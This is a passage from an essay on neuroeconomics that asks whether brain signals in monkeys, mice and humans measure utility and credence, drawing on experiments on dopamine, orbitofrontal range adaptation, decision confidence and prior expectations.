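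An exchange rate contains less information than a utility function. To summarise a session with the single number 4.1, we have to assume that each extra drop is worth as much as the last. The monkeys also knew exactly what they would get, so we can't infer from their choices how they would weigh the same amounts in a gamble.

### Delayed money and risky juice

In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher scanned people who were choosing between $20 immediately and a larger sum later. A common formula for the present value of a delayed sum is

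value = amount / (1 + *k* × delay),

where *k* measures how impatient the person is. Someone who is indifferent between $20 now and $40 in 30 days has a *k* of 1/30 per day. For her, $60 in 60 days is worth 60 / (1 + 2), which is also $20. Kable and Glimcher estimated each person's impatience from choices and found that activity in several regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex, followed the discounted values.

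Such activity might instead come from comparing the two amounts, comparing the two delays and combining the results, without working out what either option is worth. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* fitted models of both methods to people's choices about delayed rewards. The strengths of preference in the two models had an average correlation of 0.66, so brain activity that follows one will usually appear to follow the other.

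Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, used gambles to measure something closer to the decision theorist's utility. They gave 0.1 ml of juice a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml for certain and an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml, so 0.76 ml had a utility of 0.5. The researchers then used 0.76 ml as a prize in new gambles to find the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and continued until they had a smooth curve. Their method is the standard gamble, except that they fixed the chance at 50% and adjusted the certain amount.

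Both monkeys had S-shaped utility curves. They liked risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when the amounts were large. The curves also predicted how much the monkeys would value 12 new gambles.

The researchers then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons, which fire more when a reward is better than expected. In each of three gambles, the better prize was 0.15 ml of juice more than the average. If the neurons tracked only the amount of extra juice, they would respond equally to all three prizes, but an extra 0.15 ml adds more utility in the steep middle of the utility curve than at either end. The response was about twice as large in the middle, with an effect size of 1.4 compared with 0.7 and 0.6 at the ends. The neurons' firing therefore seems to reflect marginal utility, the utility added by a little more juice. Marginal utility is a sensible quantity to compare with firing rates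 because it doesn't depend on where the zero of the utility scale is set.

The result also bears on whether utility measures strength of desire or partly reflects attitudes to risk. The dopamine cells followed the same curve when juice arrived unexpectedly outside the task, with no gamble involved. This is some evidence that the curve shows how much the juice mattered to the monkeys, and not only how they felt about gambling. But the study used only two monkeys, and across all the cells the researchers found no clear relation between the cells' responses and utility when a reward was smaller than expected.

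### Firing rates that depend on the range of offers

A utility scale should give an outcome the same number whatever the other options are, but the firing rates of orbitofrontal cells depend on those options. Rustichini and colleagues report that the cells for each juice adapt to the range of amounts on offer, so that their full range of firing rates covers the range of values available.

Suppose these cells fire up to 20 times a second above their resting rate. If juice A comes in amounts from 0 to 2 drops and juice B in amounts from 0 to 5 drops, then one drop of A raises the rate by 10, and so do 2.5 drops of B. A monkey that chose by comparing the two rates would treat one drop of A as worth 2.5 drops of B. If we then offer up to 10 drops of B, it takes 5 drops of B to raise the rate by 10, so the exchange rate should double to 5 drops of B for one drop of A.

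The researchers tested this in 220 sessions by halving or doubling the range of one juice partway through. The exchange rates hardly changed. The ratio between the two exchange rates averaged 1.006, whereas it would have been 2 if the monkeys had compared firing rates directly. Something must therefore correct for the adaptation before the monkey chooses. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that the connections from these cells to the next stage of the decision change in strength to match the range.

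Adaptation still helps the monkey because brain cells are noisy. If a range of 20 spikes a second covers 0 to 100 drops, one extra drop adds 0.2 spikes a second, which the noise can easily hide. If the same range covers 0 to 10 drops, one extra drop adds 2. Rustichini and colleagues prove that when firing rates rise in a straight line with value, adaptation gives the animal the highest average payoff, even after the correction.

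A researcher would therefore need to know the range of each juice, as well as the firing rates, to read the monkey's utilities from these cells. The structural realist allows us to change the numbers and the formula together but still requires one conversion for all utilities. Here the conversion differs between juices and changes with the menu. The firing rates and the strength of the connections may together contain a fixed scale, but nobody has measured it.

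The monkeys' choices seem to reflect a fixed utility scale more than their neurons do. When Stauffer and colleagues measured utility again with amounts from 0 to 0.5 ml, they found only the first part of the original S-shaped curve. If utility had adapted to the new range, they should have found a smaller copy of the whole curve.

### Changing the activity

To find out whether animals use these signals to choose, researchers have to interfere with the signals. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta and colleagues (2020) passed electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. A low current increased the value of individual offers and shifted choices in a predictable direction. A high current made choices more variable, which the researchers think happened because it disrupted both the valuation and the comparison of offers.

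Range adaptation helps explain how a current could favour one juice even though the cells for both juices lie close together. The same few extra spikes represent more value when a juice's values span a wide range than when they span a narrow one. A current that excites both groups of cells equally should therefore favour the juice with the wider range.

Experiments that switch off the orbitofrontal cortex in rodents have given conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that switching off the medial part had no effect on rats' choices between goods. The inactivation did work, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a different task. An earlier experiment on the lateral part had also found no effect on choice. But when Kuwabara and colleagues switched off the lateral part in mice, the exchange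 rate between juices changed erratically and choices became more variable. The difference in species can't fully explain the conflict, since Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed the orbitofrontal cortex in another task. Animals may have more than one way to choose, and only some tasks may depend on this area.

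### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may usually choose without computing values, though they accept that people can compute them if they have to. By a value they mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers all goods and doesn't depend on the alternatives.

Someone choosing between apartments could compare the rents, and look at the floor area only if the rents were similar. Psychologists have shown that such simple rules reproduce many patterns in risky choice, including the fourfold pattern, without assigning a value to any option. A process like this can still produce signals that correlate with value. When a swarm of bees looks for a new home, each scout checks only three or four of about twenty relevant features, and checks them badly. If the site seems good enough,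 the scout advertises it to other bees, and scouts for different sites compete for followers. The strength of a scout's signal is related to the value of the site, but the competition largely determines the choice, and no bee adds up all the features.

Hayden and Niv's main alternative is that animals learn directly what to do. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learning system can strengthen actions that turn out better than expected and weaken those that turn out worse, until its tendencies to perform the four actions are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The system then always gets the most juice, but nobody could tell from its tendencies that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

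Some human choices fit this account. In an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the punishing option, although occasional rewards are clearly better than occasional punishments. This would be a strange mistake if they had learned the options' values, but it makes sense if they had learned which option to choose within each pair, because they were repeating a choice that had worked before.

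Hayden and Niv also doubt that the recordings show values. Most orbitofrontal cells have no relation to value, and among the rest, some fire more for better options and others fire less. This could happen if the cells encoded which option was present. If a cell fires at a different random rate for each of three options, there are six possible orders of the rates. Two of them match the order of the options' values, either rising or falling, so a third of such cells would appear to follow value. With four options, one in twelve would.

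This is a good objection to experiments with a few familiar options, but it applies less well to the experiments on satiety, because a cell that encodes the identity of a juice should keep responding to it in the same way after the monkey has had enough of it. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, describe the orbitofrontal cortex as a "value-making" network. Such a network would also need cells that represent the features from which it computes a value, so it is not surprising that some cells have no relation to value.

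The learning account also keeps some role for value. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that a system that learns from different kinds of reward has to add them up somehow, so it seems to need a common scale when rewards arrive. They object mainly to the idea that the brain uses such a scale when it chooses.

Relative signals are harder for the value theory to explain. In an early monkey experiment, orbitofrontal cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Range adaptation could produce this pattern, but Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to say the cells encode which option the animal prefers. The signal would then result from the comparison and could not supply the values being compared. The cells that Rustichini and colleagues studied fit this explanation less well, because they tracked the amount of one juice and adapted to that juice's own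 range. If they encoded a preference, they should also have responded to the amount of the other juice on offer.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If a monkey has learned that one picture means 0.05 ml of juice and another means 0.1 ml, two copies of the first picture should produce the same activity as one copy of the second, even if the monkey has never seen the pair before. Since both displays mean the same amount of juice, this result would show that the cells respond to the pictures' value and not to the pictures themselves. The activity need not add up this way for two different goods, because a person can value bread and butter together more than the sum of their separate values.

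### Whether a neural quantity could be utility

Even a signal that passed every test might encode only preference, not value. Suppose we find cells whose firing always matches the values we infer from a monkey's choices. Hayden and Niv ask how we could tell which the cells encode. We would need a case in which the monkey prefers one option although the other has more value to it. But we infer value from preference, so we have no independent way to identify such a case. They call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem".

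Comparing choices between the same goods under different conditions can help show whether the brain encodes utilities. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* examined monkeys that were offered two juices one after the other, which makes their choices less accurate and more biased than when they see both offers together. If some of the bias arises after cells in the brain have registered what each juice is worth, the cells' signals will not match the monkey's choices. That mismatch would be informative, but we can call the signal correct and the choice biased only if we already treat the monkey's choices in some other condition as the standard.

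In *The Futile Search for True Utility* (2013), the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli gives more general reasons, both empirical and conceptual, to doubt that economists should base their theory of decision on a neural or psychological quantity.

Neuroscientists have found signals related to value in so many places that *Representations of Value in the Brain* asks in its subtitle whether they are "an embarrassment of riches". *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) reports that even the brain area for taste represents how much a monkey values the juice it has chosen. If two of these signals ranked the juices differently, we would probably call the one that matched the monkey's choices its utility. We would then still be using preference to define utility, and the recordings would not have corrected the utilities we infer from choices.

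A realist can reply that measurement often begins this way. People first defined temperature by how thermometers behaved, and later identified it with the motion of molecules. They accepted the new definition because it explained many other things, and they could then use it to correct thermometers. Scientists might accept a neural quantity as utility for the same reason if it explained how an animal chooses, how hard it works for a reward and how long it hesitates. But the prices people put on long shots have little connection with their choices between them, so a single quantity may not explain all this behaviour. If the brain uses one quantity for choosing and another for pricing, the word "utility" may not refer to anything outside a particular task.

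### Confidence, uncertainty and expectation

Neuroscientists have looked for probabilities in much the same way. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, trained monkeys to judge which way a cloud of flickering dots was moving. A correct answer earned a reward, but on some trials the monkey could instead take a smaller, certain reward. If the certain reward is worth 0.7 times as much as the larger one, an expected utility maximiser should take it whenever its credence in its own answer is below 0.7.

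The monkeys chose the guaranteed reward when they were less certain. When they could have taken it but chose to answer, they were right more often than when they had to answer. This held even for exact repeats of the same dots, so the monkeys must have relied on something in their own brains and not only on the difficulty of the display. The activity of the parietal cortex neurons that helped form the decision also reflected how certain the monkey was. In a statement from the University of Washington, the researchers concluded that a decision leaves behind "a quantity that represents a degree of belief".

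It is less clear how the neurons represent this quantity. In the usual model, evidence for each direction builds up separately, and the monkey chooses whichever total first reaches a threshold. *Population Representation of the Confidence in a Decision* points out that the winning total is therefore the same for easy and hard decisions, so the brain can't use it to judge how likely the choice is to be correct. The brain would have to use something else, such as how long the decision took or how close the other total came to the threshold.

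Researchers have also looked for uncertainty in the visual system. In 2020, Edgar Walker and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys that were classifying tilted patterns. They used the activity on each trial to estimate how likely each possible tilt was. The estimated uncertainty varied between trials even when the pattern was the same, and this variation helped to predict how the monkey would classify the pattern.

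Chetverikov and Jehee (2023), in *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution*, used brain scans to estimate distributions of this kind in people watching moving objects. A fast object leaves a streak in vision that shows the line it is moving along but not which way it is going. The distributions accordingly had two peaks, and these predicted the direction and size of people's errors. Researchers also disagree about how cells could represent a distribution. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, propose that the cells' activity at each moment represents one sample from the distribution, so it varies more when the person is less certain.

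The largest study, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025), is about what mice expect before they see anything. It used data that the International Brain Laboratory had collected from 139 mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to move it to the centre. The pattern appeared on one side with a probability of 0.8 for 20 to 100 trials, and then the more likely side switched without warning.

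On some trials the pattern was invisible, so the mice had to guess from past trials. They were right 58.7% of the time. An ideal observer that estimated each side's probability from past trials, and chose each side with that probability, would have been right 61.1% of the time. The mice also took about twice as long as this observer to adjust after a switch. Their expectations affected their choices most when the pattern was invisible and hardly at all when it was very clear, which suggests they were not just turning the wheel one way out of habit.

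The researchers then tried to predict the ideal observer's probability from brain activity before each trial. They succeeded in 73 of 242 regions, from areas that handle vision to areas that control movement. On trials where the mice could see nothing, they were more likely to choose the right side when the probability predicted from their brain activity was higher for that side.

### Whether these signals are credences

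The mouse experiment has the same difficulty as bets on rain. When the pattern was invisible, the probability that it was on the right was also the probability that choosing the right would bring a reward. A signal that tracks one would also track the other, so it might represent how good an action is rather than how likely an event is. We could separate the two by varying the rewards. Suppose a mouse has a credence of 0.6 that the pattern is on the right, but a correct left choice earns two units of reward and a correct right choice earns one. The pattern is more likely to be on the right, but choosing the left has the higher expected reward (0.4 × 2 = 0.8, against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6).

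In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) varied the rewards in a similar way while mice judged the pitch of sounds. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex combined the expected reward with the choice. But the researchers could tell from activity in the auditory cortex which sound the mouse had heard, whatever the rewards were. The brain therefore seems to keep some information about the world separate from information about rewards, as a realist about credences would hope. But a record of what the mouse heard is only evidence for a belief, and the mouse could have that evidence without drawing the right conclusion from it.

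We also can't tell from the mouse data which number the brain uses. Findling and colleagues repeated their analysis with log odds, which turn probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 into about −1.4, 0 and 1.4, and found them in 92 regions. A structural realist need not choose between the two. If later stages of the decision handle log odds in the right way, log odds are the same credences in another notation, like Zynda's numbers from 1 to 10. A more serious worry is that the brain activity may reflect only a running average of where the pattern recently appeared. The researchers looked for the ideal observer's probability, which they had calculated from past trials, and a running average would rise and fall with this probability even in an animal with no opinion about where the pattern will appear next.

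A credence differs from such a running average mostly in how many different things it affects. The walker's credence in rain influences whether she takes an umbrella, waters her garden or accepts a bet. In the experiments with dots and striped patterns, each signal guided one response that the animals had learned through long training. We would have more reason to call a signal a credence if the animal could use it straight away in a new task with different rewards.

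A person's credence also reflects everything she knows. Suppose someone watches a display of dots that seem to move right, but the friend who programmed it tells her they are moving left. Activity in her visual cortex might still fit a 70% probability of rightward movement, even though she is almost certain that the dots are moving left and would bet on it. That activity would reflect only the visual evidence, so her credence would have to be encoded somewhere that also reflects what her friend said.
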